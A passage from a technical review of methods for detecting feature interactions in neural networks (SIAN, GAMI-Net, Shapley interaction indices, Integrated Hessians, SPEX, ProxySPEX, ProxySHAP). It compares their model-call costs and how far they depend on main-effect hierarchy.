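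Enouen and Liu also used the search to choose triples of features for NODE-GAM, an additive model built from smooth decision trees. Adding the triples reduced the error from 0.222 to 0.175 on California Housing and from 0.521 to 0.496 on Wine Quality.

### Why SIAN falls short on Song Year and Higgs

On Song Year and Higgs, even the SIAN with sets of up to five features does worse than the full network. Enouen and Liu infer that these tasks have important interactions among more than five features. Performance improves steadily as the maximum set size increases, which is consistent with this, but the search may instead have missed interactions among five or fewer features.

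Their own results give a reason to doubt the inference. The version of NODE-GAM limited to pairwise interactions reached 0.806 on Song Year and 0.811 on Higgs. It closed half of the gap between the largest SIAN and the full network on Song Year, and 43 per cent of the gap on Higgs, so larger interactions are not needed to explain that much of the shortfall. NODE-GAM may have included pairs that the search missed, or its trees may have fitted the same pairs better.

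SIAN's subnetworks are also much smaller than the full network, with hidden layers of 16, 12 and 8 units instead of 256, 128 and 64, so some of the gap could come from fitting the terms poorly, even if the list of terms is correct.

Training a SIAN with every pair, 378 for Higgs and 4,005 for Song Year, would help separate these explanations. If it predicted better than the SIAN with only the selected pairs, the search must have missed useful ones. Enouen and Liu trained all-pairs SIANs on the wine, bicycle and housing data to measure speed. Training took from 41 seconds to about six minutes on one graphics card, but in that comparison they reported only training time and disk size, not prediction error.

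Scoring all pairs would also have taken little computation. With 90 features, each row requires 1 + 90 + 4,005 = 4,096 outputs per context, so 1,000 validation rows in two contexts require about 8.2 million. At the speed of LENS on similarly small models, this would take roughly a second. Hierarchy becomes necessary for larger sets of features, since 90 features form about 44 million sets of five.

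### GAMI-Net and its hierarchy rule

*GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020), an earlier additive network, comes closer to main-effect-first screening. It first trains one small network per feature, with no interactions. It then ranks the features by the variance of their fitted curves and adds them one at a time, stopping once further features would improve the validation error by less than about 1 per cent.

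GAMI-Net uses weak hierarchy, so a pair is eligible if at least one of its features survives. It ranks the eligible pairs by how well small tree-like models of each pair fit the remaining error. It then trains networks for the top 20 pairs, prunes the weak ones and retrains everything left.

A fitted curve can reveal a main effect that a straight line misses, such as the U-shape in Turlach's example, but not a feature whose average effect is zero at every value. For f = 1 + x + xy, GAMI-Net would discard y but could still find the pair through x. For f = xy, GAMI-Net would discard both features, while SIAN could keep them.

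Yang and colleagues tested the rule by removing it and found almost no change in prediction error:

| Data set | Features | Error or score with the rule | Without the rule | Pairs the rule excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated function | 100 | 1.044 (error) | 1.045 | 4,371 of 4,950 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 93.33 (area under the curve, %) | 93.33 | 10 of 120 |
| Bike sharing | 12 | 53.68 (error) | 53.68 | 3 of 66 |

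The last column is calculated from the number of features that survived in the fits Yang and colleagues describe (6, 11 and 9). On the two real tables, the rule excluded so few pairs that removing it could hardly have made a difference. The simulation excluded many more, but both of its planted interactions involve features with main effects, so it could not reveal the rule's weakness. Yang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the bank result as a sign that predictive performance naturally favours models that follow the rule.

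They also compared GAMI-Net with other models on 20 more tables, one of which had 266 features and so 35,245 possible pairs. GAMI-Net's accuracy was competitive, but the comparison did not include a version of GAMI-Net without the hierarchy rule.

### Larger tables and searches without hierarchy

The SIAN and GAMI-Net papers don't report how many interactions screening missed. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers much larger tables, but mostly uses methods that replace hierarchical search instead of measuring how many interactions it misses.

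*Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (Hung, Lin and Calhoun, 2025) presents a method designed for studies with about 500 observations and 11,000 features. Before training any network, the method screens each feature for an "effect footprint", the average response as a function of that feature. It then considers pairs only among the features that pass. Hung and colleagues contrast this with hierarchy because their final model may contain an interaction without separate main-effect terms. But a footprint is a main effect in the averaged sense, and by their theorem it vanishes for XOR and for products of independent centred features.

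They regard these cases as rare in practice, partly because real features are correlated. Correlation does help. If two normal features with mean 0 and variance 1 have correlation ρ, the footprint of their product x₁x₂ is ρx₁², which an analyst can detect by fitting a curve. Independent random masks don't provide this help, and a nonzero footprint can still be too small to detect in 500 observations.

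Other methods select interactions during training. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) train models with a fixed number of pair terms, up to 500, that learn which two features to use in each. Neither feature needs a main effect. Their models ran on tables with 500 to 5,000 features, while versions with a term for every pair ran out of memory above about 100 features. Their models also outperformed earlier additive networks restricted to features preselected by mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence. That comparison supports selection during training, but doesn't show how much of the advantage came from interactions that preselection had removed.

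*SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) goes further by determining during training how many features each term combines. Each term applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of one-feature functions. Training concentrates the weights on a few features, and the method then sets the negligible weights to zero. Under additional assumptions, Park and colleagues prove that the selected sets of features include all true interactions with probability tending to one. The theorem concerns the best-fitting model, which gradient training may not reach. They applied SCAN to 12,502 gene-expression variables to predict how breast cancer responds to treatment, so a main-effect stage is no longer the only practical option for a table of this size.

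*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searches a trained network for interactions on small tables, without a main-effect stage. Its method, TabDistill, applies SPEX to TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables, and passes the most frequent interactions to an additive model. The paper compares TabDistill with FAST, which *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes as fitting main effects first and then adding the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. Across 79 data sets and nine methods, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 on regression tasks, against 4.64 for FAST, and 3.05 on classification tasks, against 3.81 for FAST.

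FAST does not discard features by their main effects, so this is not a test of hierarchical screening. All 79 tables also had fewer than ten features, and so at most 36 pairs, which is few enough to include every pair in the model. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) does this for French motor insurance. Its model shares one network across all pairs and predicted claims better than the earlier neural networks tested.

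None of these papers runs a hierarchical search and an exhaustive one on the same trained network and counts the interactions that only the exhaustive search finds. LENS, from Gao and Sun, could serve as the exhaustive search in that comparison.

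## What full interaction attribution costs today

A main-effect screen can miss interactions, so it is worth using only if it saves enough computation to justify that risk. Scoring every pair takes seconds for the small networks that analysts fit to tabular data. For a language model, each mask requires a model call that may take a second, so the number of calls limits which methods are practical.

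### The Shapley interaction index

Many methods estimate an index from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the network's output is the payoff. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of the change it causes when it joins the features already present. Grabisch and Roubens extended the idea to groups of features in 1999. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, give the general formula, which for a pair i and j among n features becomes

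φ(i, j) = Σ [t! (n − 2 − t)! / (n − 1)!] · Δᵢⱼ(T).

The sum runs over all sets T that contain neither i nor j, t is the number of features in T, and Δᵢⱼ(T) is the four-call difference when the mask also keeps T:

Δᵢⱼ(T) = f(T ∪ {i, j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T).

The weights are the probabilities of drawing each set by choosing its size t uniformly from 0 to n − 2 and then choosing a set of that size uniformly at random. Masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2 instead weight all sets equally, and averaging over them gives the Banzhaf interaction index. With 500 features, these masks nearly always keep between 215 and 285, while the Shapley index gives nearly empty and nearly full inputs as much weight as half-full ones.

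The choice of how to average over masks matters most for large combinations of features. For two features in a 20-feature AND, like those used to test Archipelago, the average interaction over uniform masks is 1/262,144, while the Shapley interaction index is 1/19.

Kang and colleagues write the Shapley index in terms of Fourier coefficients. The index for a pair is four times the sum of the pair's own coefficient, a third of the coefficient of each four-feature set containing the pair, a fifth of the coefficient of each six-feature set containing it, and so on. An analyst who already knows the large coefficients can therefore compute the index without further model calls.

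Without such knowledge, computing an exact value requires the output for every mask. For a given pair, each of the 2ⁿ masks appears in exactly one of the four-call differences, always with a nonzero weight, so a change in the output for any single mask changes the index. The same 2ⁿ outputs can be used for every pair, so computing the index for one pair takes as many model calls as computing it for all of them.

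### How far enumeration reaches

At one second per model call, evaluating every mask takes under five hours for 14 features, 12 days for 20 and more than a year for 25. Published benchmarks stop at about these sizes. *shapiq* (2024) describes a library that offers 100 combinations of application, data set and model, and stores the output for every mask when there are at most 16 features. An analyst could use these outputs to count how often strongly interacting pairs lack main effects, without calling a model again.

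Fumagalli and colleagues tested their method on real models with 8 to 16 features, including a classifier of film-review excerpts that were 14 word pieces long, and on artificial functions with 20 and 40 features. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), Thies, Baniecki and colleagues used exhaustive evaluation for up to 25 features. Beyond that, they relied on models whose structure allows a shortcut, such as decision trees, for which the exact index can be computed from the leaves. No comparable shortcut exists for a language model that an analyst can only query.

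Sampling masks avoids the exponential computation, but the Shapley weights make the estimates noisy. Thies and colleagues prove that, with uniformly sampled mask sizes, the variance of the standard estimator for pairs grows in proportion to n/m, where m is the number of masks. The variance of a Fourier coefficient estimated from uniformly sampled masks does not grow with n in this way.

The extra factor comes from rare masks with large weights. With 500 features, the mask that keeps only i and j carries 1/499 of the index, but the sampler draws it about once in 62 million attempts. When it appears, the estimator must multiply the network's output for that mask by about 125,000. Evaluating this mask separately for each pair would take 124,750 calls, about as many as the exhaustive search at a single reference.

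### Regression on all pairs

Fumagalli and colleagues' KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the index by regression. It first fits the single-feature scores whose sums best reproduce the outputs, then fits one term per pair to the remaining error.

In the invented example, the Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", and the score with neither word is 1. Adding the value for "never" predicts a score of 2.5 when only that word is present, but the true score is −1. Adding the value for "fails" predicts 1.5, but the true score is −2. Both predictions are 3.5 too high because each Shapley value includes half of the interaction of 7, which occurs only when both words are present. In its second step, KernelSHAP-IQ fits the pair scores that best account for such errors across all sampled masks. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives the exact index for pairs when the regression includes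 every mask.

The method fits single features first but discards none of them, so it can find a pair whose features have no main effects. An example from the housing data also shows why averaged main effects often accompany interactions. In a small network that predicts Californian house prices, latitude has a sizeable Shapley value for a property in San Francisco. When the explanation includes pairs, latitude's separate contribution almost vanishes, and most of it moves to the combination of latitude and longitude. This resembles AND, where a feature does little alone but has an averaged main effect because of its partner.

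The number of pairs limits the method. With 500 features, the regression has 124,750 unknown pair scores, so it needs at least that many masks unless the analyst adds an assumption such as sparsity. Solving it involves a matrix with 15.6 billion entries, which takes up 125 gigabytes at double precision. Thies and colleagues describe KernelSHAP-IQ's running time as quadratic in n, the number of features. For ordinary least squares with a term for every pair, they give an amount of computation proportional to m·n⁴, where m is the number of masks. Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the computation by 16, even if the number of masks stays the same.

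In tests on 54 data sets, KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes gave the most accurate pairwise scores at around 30 features when it was given many masks. It became infeasible in more settings as the number of features grew. ProxySHAP, developed by the researchers who ran the tests, avoids needing a term for every pair by fitting decision trees to the masked outputs.

### Second derivatives along a path

An analyst with access to a network's weights can differentiate the output instead of masking features. As in the algorithms of Tyagi and colleagues, a nonzero second derivative with respect to two features reveals an interaction. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, turned this into an interaction score called Integrated Hessians. (The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives.)

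The method builds on Integrated Gradients, a single-feature score that averages a feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This score is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply the same operation to it again. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

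where α and β run from 0 to 1 and the derivative is taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). All these points lie on the same straight line. For text, the line has to run through the vectors that represent words inside the network, so most of its points correspond to no actual sentence.

For f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the integral of αβ is 1/4, so the pair receives 1/4 in each of its two positions in the table, Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁. Each feature's score with itself is also 1/4, which accounts for the other half of the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, but they are on a different scale from the four-call difference, which is 1 here.

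The sum also provides a check on accuracy. A computer approximates the integral using a finite number of points, and the scores should still add up to roughly the change in output. Janizek and colleagues find that about 50 points are enough for most problems and that none of theirs needed more than 300.

#### The cost of a full table

Differentiating the network once gives the slopes for all features. Differentiating the slope for feature i again gives the second derivatives for i and every other feature, which form one row of the Hessian. This second step, called a Hessian-vector product, takes a small multiple of the compute of an ordinary model call. The full Hessian requires one product per feature at each point on the path, so 500 features require 25,000 products with 50 points and 150,000 with 300 points.

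One product gives a feature's interactions with all the others at one point. If screening keeps 40 of 500 features, 2,000 products give the interactions of those 40 with all 500 at 50 points. Weak hierarchy therefore takes no more products than strong hierarchy. With four-call differences, weak hierarchy takes 19,681 calls, compared with 1,281 for strong hierarchy.

Janizek and colleagues give a higher count of passes through the network, proportional to the number of path points times the square of the number of features. In practice, graphics processors compute many of the derivatives in parallel. On a five-layer network with 500 input features, Integrated Hessians was faster than several methods that score each pair separately. Sampling the Shapley index for 1,000 examples of this size would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

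#### Smoothness

The method requires a network with informative second derivatives. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. All its interactions come from the bends between the linear pieces, so the method scores every pair zero even if the network computes strong interactions.

Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of the form log(1 + e^(βx))/β, after training. A larger β keeps the curve closer to ReLU but concentrates the second derivatives near the former bends, where a coarse set of path points can miss them. For a network with one layer, they prove a bound on the number of points needed. The bound grows with β², so doubling β quadruples it. Earlier work shows that smoothing barely changes outputs and single-feature scores, but the original network's second derivatives are not a useful reference for checking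 the interaction scores.

Integrated Hessians can detect an interaction between features that have no main effects. Janizek and colleagues applied it to a network that had learned XOR, using an input with both features on and a baseline with both off. Integrated Gradients gave each feature a score of zero, while Integrated Hessians gave their interaction a score of −5.48. The second derivatives at the input would not have revealed the interaction, because the output is flat there.

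Another test measured how well the scores rank known interactions, using artificial data with 10 features and 20 interacting pairs. In one version each interaction was a product of two independent normal features with mean zero, so no feature had a main effect. Integrated Hessians ranked the pairs better than the faster methods in the comparison and as well as a sampled Shapley index. Ten features are too few to show whether the ranking stays this accurate when there are enough features for the method's speed to matter.

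### How SPEX finds interactions without listing them

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, needs only the network's outputs and never forms a list of all pairs. It looks for the large Fourier coefficients and assumes that there are few of them (sparsity) and that each involves only a few features (low degree). In the main experiments it works as follows:

1. **Building the masks.** Assign each feature at random to some of eight switches. For each of the 2⁸ = 256 settings of the switches, make a mask that keeps a feature if an odd number of its switches are on.
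2. **Adding coefficients together.** Run the network on the 256 masks and compute the Fourier transform of the outputs. This gives 256 sums. Every coefficient of the full function falls into exactly one of them, and coefficients in the same sum add up.
3. **Reversing groups of features.** Run the 256 masks again with a chosen group of features reversed, so that the mask hides those it kept and keeps those it hid. A coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its features. Repeat this for other groups, 50 in all when there are 500 features.
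4. **Decoding.** If one large coefficient dominates a sum, its pattern of sign changes reveals which features it belongs to.
5. **Message passing.** Use three independent assignments of features to switches. After identifying a coefficient, subtract it from the sums that contain it under all three assignments. This may leave another coefficient isolated, so continue until nothing new appears.

To illustrate the last step with the invented example, suppose the first assignment puts the pair's coefficient of 1.75 and the coefficient of −0.75 for "never" in the same sum, which then equals 1. SPEX cannot identify either coefficient from that sum alone. If "never" is alone in its sum under the second assignment, SPEX identifies it there, subtracts −0.75 from the first sum, and decodes the remaining 1.75 as the pair.

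#### The error-correcting code

Small coefficients in the same sum act as noise and can reverse some of the signs in step 3. SPEX therefore chooses its groups from a BCH code, an error-correcting code that digital communication systems have used to recover messages with a few wrong bits. Here, the message is the set of features. Kang and colleagues prove that decoding succeeds if the number of features in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. Decoding a pair is therefore guaranteed to work with up to three wrong signs out of 50, but decoding a set of five features is guaranteed only if every sign is correct. SPEX also tries changing the least certain signs, which can recover some sets that the guarantee doesn't cover.

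These steps don't depend on hierarchy. A pair's coefficient can stand out in its sum even if both single-feature coefficients are zero, so SPEX can find an XOR as easily as any other pair with a coefficient of the same size.

#### How many coefficients fit

Decoding requires sparsity because it starts from isolated coefficients. With 100 large coefficients, each has a 68 per cent chance of being alone in its sum under one assignment and a 97 per cent chance under at least one of three. With 1,000, these chances fall to 2 and 6 per cent, leaving message passing little to start from. If all 124,750 pairs of 500 features mattered equally, each sum would contain about 487 of them. Adding a switch doubles the number of sums, but also the number of model calls.

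The number of features matters much less, because it affects only the number of groups to reverse. SPEX makes 3 · 256 · 51 = 39,168 calls for 500 features and 43,008 for 1,000. For 93 to 215 features, Kang and colleagues list 31,488 calls with eight switches and 7,872 with six. Butler and colleagues give a figure between those two, about 20,000 calls, for 100 features and interactions of up to five features.

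SPEX does not save model calls on short inputs. It uses 21,504 calls for 14 features, which have only 16,384 possible masks, so an analyst could get exact results with fewer calls by evaluating every mask.

### What SPEX recovers

Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness on 10,000 random masks per input. The comparison below shows the best single-feature method and, where feasible, the best regression with a term for every set of features up to a given size.

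| Task and number of features | Single features, R² | All sets up to a given size, R² | SPEX, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 (pairs) | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.82 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | not feasible | 0.67 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | not feasible | 0.55 |
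| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.84 (sets of four) | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.72 (triples) | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 (pairs) | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

SPEX has a reported gain of up to 20 per cent over single-feature methods on large inputs. It improves on those methods at every length, but by less on the longest texts. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, SPEX does slightly better than the best regression on inputs of 8 to 15 sentences and slightly worse on inputs of 16 to 63. Its main advantage on this test is that it can also handle longer inputs.

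The explanations also contain fewer terms as reviews get longer, falling from an average of 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words to 82 for those of 1,024 to 2,047. The number of calls grows less than threefold over this range, so it is more plausible that many coefficients in longer reviews are too small to distinguish from noise than that those reviews involve fewer interactions. This is another reason not to treat a short list from SPEX as evidence of sparsity.

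HotpotQA allows a different check because human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question, at most three in these examples. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated the average share of sentences in them that the annotators had marked. SPEX scored higher at every number of masks tested than two indices that list every set of up to three sentences. In one input of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction contained exactly the three marked sentences.

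This score depends more on finding relevant sentences than on combining them correctly. A list of annotated sentences in the wrong combinations would still get full marks. The annotations also record what a person needs to answer the question, which may differ from what a model uses.

SPEX can lose its advantage over a lasso fitted to single features when model calls are limited. Butler and colleagues gave each method 8·n·log₂n masks, about 36,000 for 500 features and 5,300 for 100, and used it to find the features whose removal changes the output most. SPEX outperformed the lasso on film reviews but not on DROP, HotpotQA or captioned images.

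### The price that screening has to beat

SPEX needs more calls than some alternatives when the goal is to find only pairs. Testing all pairs of 500 features with shared random masks takes about 9,400 calls, by the earlier estimate. Most of SPEX's additional calls go toward finding sets of three, four or five features, which are far too numerous to list. Kang and colleagues suggest that a refined version should fit a lasso directly to all small sets when the input is short enough.

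Screening by averaged main effects has to take fewer than those 9,400 calls to be an improvement. Screening by removal should instead be compared with the exhaustive search at the same single reference, since neither averages over contexts. Butler and colleagues' ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs. By relying on hierarchy, it matches SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls and needs no separate screening stage.

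In the comparison below, F is the pair's coefficient and V is the unexplained variance. The random-mask figures use F = 0.05 and V = 1, and are rough thresholds for detection, not guarantees. The ProxySPEX figure applies the tenfold saving to SPEX's count. Integrated Hessians needs Hessian-vector products, which take more compute than ordinary calls.

| Method | Calls for n features | Calls at n = 500 | Main assumption | Can it find a pair with no main effects? |
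|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley index | 2ⁿ | 3 · 10¹⁵⁰ | none | yes |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, all pairs | at least n(n − 1)/2 | at least 124,750 | enough masks to fit every pair | yes |
| Four-call difference, all pairs | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 | 125,251 | one reference is representative | yes, if it interacts at that reference |
| Shared random masks, all pairs | about 2V·ln(n²/2)/F² | 9,400 | the pair's coefficient is large enough | yes |
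| Integrated Hessians | 50n to 300n products | 25,000 to 150,000 | smooth network, access to its weights | yes |
| SPEX, eight switches | about 768 · (1 + 5·log₂n) | 39,168 | sparsity, low degree | yes |
| ProxySPEX | about a tenth of SPEX | 3,900 | sparsity, low degree, hierarchy | not reliably |
| Main effects first, random masks, 40 kept | about 2V·ln(n)/F², with a small addition for stage two | 5,300 | strong hierarchy, large main effects | no |
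| Main effects first, by removal, 40 kept | 1 + n + 780 | 1,281 | both features matter when removed from the full input | only if removal reveals both features |

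## Hierarchy measured in language and vision-language models

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX because it assumes that the parts of a large interaction also have large effects. Butler and colleagues checked this assumption on two trained networks before building the method. Theorems and factorial experiments cannot show whether it holds in such networks. The two networks were DistilBERT, a compact language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image.

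They took 20 samples from the film-review task and an image-captioning task. The reviews had 256 to 512 words. The captioned images had 60 to 85 features, 48 of them image patches and the rest words. For each sample they ran SPEX until the recovered Fourier coefficients reached an R² above 0.9. They then listed the k largest coefficients, for several values of k, and calculated three rates:

- The direct subset rate takes each set in the list, removes one feature at a time, and finds the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also in the list. The rate is the average of these shares.
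- The staircase rate is the share of sets in the list that one can build up from the empty set, one feature at a time, without leaving the list.
- The strong hierarchy rate is the share of sets whose subsets are all in the list.

For a pair, the staircase rate tests weak hierarchy and the strong hierarchy rate tests strong hierarchy. The empty set can appear in the list because the constant term is also a Fourier coefficient, and the empty set passes all three tests by definition. In the paper's example, the list is the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Only {1, 3} has a subset missing from the list, {3}. The direct subset rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8, the staircase rate is 1 and the strong hierarchy rate is 3/4.

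On both tasks the direct subset rate stayed above 80 per cent and the staircase rate was close to 100 per cent. The strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as k grew, though Butler and colleagues still consider it strong support. All three rates are calculated by starting from an interaction and checking its parts, which is the direction that matters for screening.

### What random placement would give

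The rates are averages over the whole list, including single features, which pass every test if the empty set is in the list. A list of mostly single features therefore scores well whether or not its interactions pass.

Suppose an input has 300 features and the top 100 coefficients belong to the empty set, 80 single features and 19 pairs placed at random. Each member of a pair has an 80/300 chance of being in the list, so the expected direct subset rate is

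(1 + 80 + 19 · 0.267)/100 = 0.86.

This baseline is already above 80 per cent, although the pairs are unrelated to the main effects. The same calculation gives very different baselines for other lists.

| List of 100, including the empty set | Direct subset rate by chance | Staircase rate by chance | Strong hierarchy rate by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 features: 80 single features, 19 pairs | 86% | 90% | 82% |
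| 300 features: 30 single features, 69 pairs | 38% | 44% | 32% |
| 70 features: all 70 single features, 29 pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A direct subset rate of 80 per cent would be strong evidence of hierarchy in the second row but no evidence in the other two. The third row could apply to the captioned images, which have so few features that a list of 100 or 200 coefficients may contain nearly all of them. Hierarchy would then hold perfectly, but a main-effect screen would not rule out any features.

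Kang and colleagues' results suggest that, for the reviews, the first row is closer to the truth than the second. On reviews of 256 to 511 words, the best explanation without interactions reached an R² of 0.62 and SPEX reached 0.76, so main effects accounted for about four fifths of the variance SPEX explained. That share doesn't measure how many of the coefficients are main effects, but it makes a list dominated by pairs unlikely.

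The staircase rate is more informative. In the first row, about ten of the 19 pairs would by chance have neither feature in the list, but a rate of 99 per cent allows only one such pair. This supports weak hierarchy, unless the lists contain very few interactions. With 94 single features and five pairs, chance alone gives a rate of 98 per cent.

A breakdown by order would settle the matter. For each k, it would give the number of single features, pairs and larger sets in the list, and the share of pairs with both, one or neither of their features also listed individually. These shares could then be compared with those expected under random placement. For screening, the breakdown should also compare the size of each pair's coefficient with the sizes of its two features' coefficients. By the earlier estimate for 500 features, a main-effect stage takes fewer masks than testing all pairs only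 if the main-effect coefficient is at least 0.73 times the pair's coefficient.

### Whether SPEX favours single features

The lists contain only what SPEX finds. The SPEX decoding guarantee allows up to four wrong signs for a single feature, three for a pair and none for a set of five.

At 300 features, SPEX uses 45 signs to identify a set. If each sign had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the guarantee would cover a single feature in 93 per cent of cases, a pair in 81 per cent, a triple in 61 per cent and a set of five in 10 per cent. The real differences are smaller because SPEX also tries changing the least certain signs and can find a coefficient under any of three assignments. SPEX is still more likely to recover small sets, which raises all three hierarchy rates.

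Requiring an R² above 0.9 limits this bias, since at most a tenth of the variance can be missing. But if the output has variance 1, that tenth could still include 40 pairwise interactions with coefficients of 0.05. Evaluating every mask on short inputs would avoid the problem.

### Boosted trees as a soft main-effect search

ProxySPEX replaces SPEX's specially designed masks with ordinary random ones and works as follows:

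1. Draw random masks and run the network on each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees that predict the output from the mask. These are small decision trees added one after another, each fitted to the error that the earlier trees leave.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and keep the largest.
4. Refit the kept coefficients to the network's outputs by regression, if cross-validation shows an improvement.

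Step 3 needs no further calls to the network. At each split, the coefficients of sets without the splitting feature are half the sum of the two branches' coefficients, and those of sets with it are half the difference. In the invented example, a tree could split on "never" and then on "fails". With "never" hidden, the scores are 1 and −2, which give a constant of −0.5 and a coefficient of 1.5 for "fails". With "never" kept, the scores are −1 and 3, which give a constant of 1 and a coefficient of −2. The half-sums are 0.25 and −0.25, and the half-differences are −0.75 and 1.75, the same four coefficients calculated at the start.

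The hierarchy assumption enters because a tree always makes the split that reduces the squared error most. Over random masks, a first split on a feature reduces the error by the square of its main-effect coefficient, so the pair's coefficient of 1.75 does not affect the first split. Splitting first on "never" reduces the error by 0.56, and splitting first on "fails" reduces it by only 0.06. After the split on "never", a split on "fails" reduces the error by 0.06 + 3.06 = 3.12, because the reduction now includes the square of the pair's coefficient. One main effect is therefore enough for the tree to find the pair, as under weak hierarchy.

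This search is less strict than a two-stage screen because it never discards a feature. Boosting also gives each feature with a main effect many chances to find a feature that interacts with it. At a learning rate of 0.1, each tree removes about a tenth of the error it could remove, so roughly 22 trees can start from the same feature before its main effect shrinks to a tenth of its original size. For a pair with no main effects, however, the first split on either feature has to happen by chance or because of another interaction.

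Butler and colleagues tested boosted trees on two kinds of planted function. The first had ten random sets of five features, each set with a random coefficient, and no smaller terms. The second also included every subset of those sets, with coefficients drawn from the same range. Boosted trees did poorly on the first kind, but on the second they did far better than a lasso on single features, a random forest or a neural network.

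These are two extremes. When a planted five-way interaction has no lower-order effects, a tree must split on four of its features before any split shows a benefit. A pair without main effects requires only one such split, so we can't infer from the failure how many of these pairs the trees would miss. The hierarchical function is an easy case, since its main effects are as large on average as its interactions. It would be more useful to test planted pairs whose main effects are a tenth or a quarter the size of the interaction.

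### What the trees gain on real inputs

With a tenth as many calls, computing time fell only about threefold on the film reviews and fivefold on the captioned images, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should approach tenfold when each call is slow.

The comparison with a lasso on single features covered these two tasks and the question-answering tests HotpotQA and DROP. Butler and colleagues used Llama language models for the question-answering tests, but the reported model size differs between the main text and the appendix, with 8 billion parameters in one and 3 billion in the other. The number of masks ranged from 2 to 8 times n·log₂n, or about 4,900 to 19,700 for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX was 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than the lasso on average. Its lead grew with the number of masks, while the lasso's faithfulness levelled off.

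This shows that interactions help to reproduce the output, but not that hierarchy is needed to find them, because the comparison did not include a lasso with a term for every pair. Such a lasso would need only 3,570 pair terms even for the largest captioned image. By the rough formula used earlier, 8,600 random masks would be enough to test every pair of words in a 300-word review for coefficients of 0.05, which is well within the range of mask counts that Butler and colleagues used.

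Another application of ProxySPEX treats each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 as a feature. A mask selects half of the images, and the output is the margin by which a network trained on that half classifies one test image correctly. An earlier study had trained 300,000 networks this way. For 60 test images, ProxySPEX used these networks' outputs to identify groups of near-duplicate training images and groups that helped only in combination. Near-duplicates behave like OR, whose features have main effects half the size of the interaction when masks keep half of the features. A greedy search should find such pairs, so this example doesn't test the difficult case of interacting features with weak main effects.

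### ProxySHAP and the interactions that trees miss

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to masked outputs but adds a correction for the trees' errors. It computes Shapley or Banzhaf interactions directly from the leaves of the trees. It then uses the same masks to estimate the interactions in the residual (the network's output minus the trees' prediction) and adds the two results.

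The correction does not depend on hierarchy. If the trees miss a pair whose features have no main effects, the pair's whole term stays in the residual. Averaging the residual times xᵢxⱼ over random masks then estimates the pair's coefficient, exactly as in a direct test of all pairs. The trees still help, because they remove other variance that would act as noise. If they explain 80 per cent of the variance of a function with 500 features, then by the rough formula it takes about 1,900 fresh random masks to detect a pair with a coefficient of 0.05, instead of 9,400.

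Yet the correction can make an explanation worse. At 1,900 masks, the estimate for each pair has an error variance of about 0.0001. Adding the estimates for all 124,750 pairs would introduce a total squared error of 13, although the entire output has a variance of 1. Adding only the few estimates that stand out would avoid most of this error. Thies and colleagues instead add the correction for every interaction of interest, so their accuracy results do not show how well it would detect missed pairs.

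For Shapley interactions among up to k features, they prove that the variance of the correction can grow as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. In their tests, it could improve pairwise scores with up to 90 features given enough masks, but it worsened scores for triples with more than 30 features.

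A comparison of ProxySHAP with earlier estimators on 54 data sets measured squared error relative to the exact interactions. ProxySHAP generally had a lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. Part of its lead over ProxySPEX comes from keeping the whole fitted function, whereas ProxySPEX kept only enough coefficients to account for 95 per cent of the sum of all the squared coefficients. The comparison also used default tree settings for ProxySPEX, instead of the tuning that Butler and colleagues use, so that both methods had the same trees.

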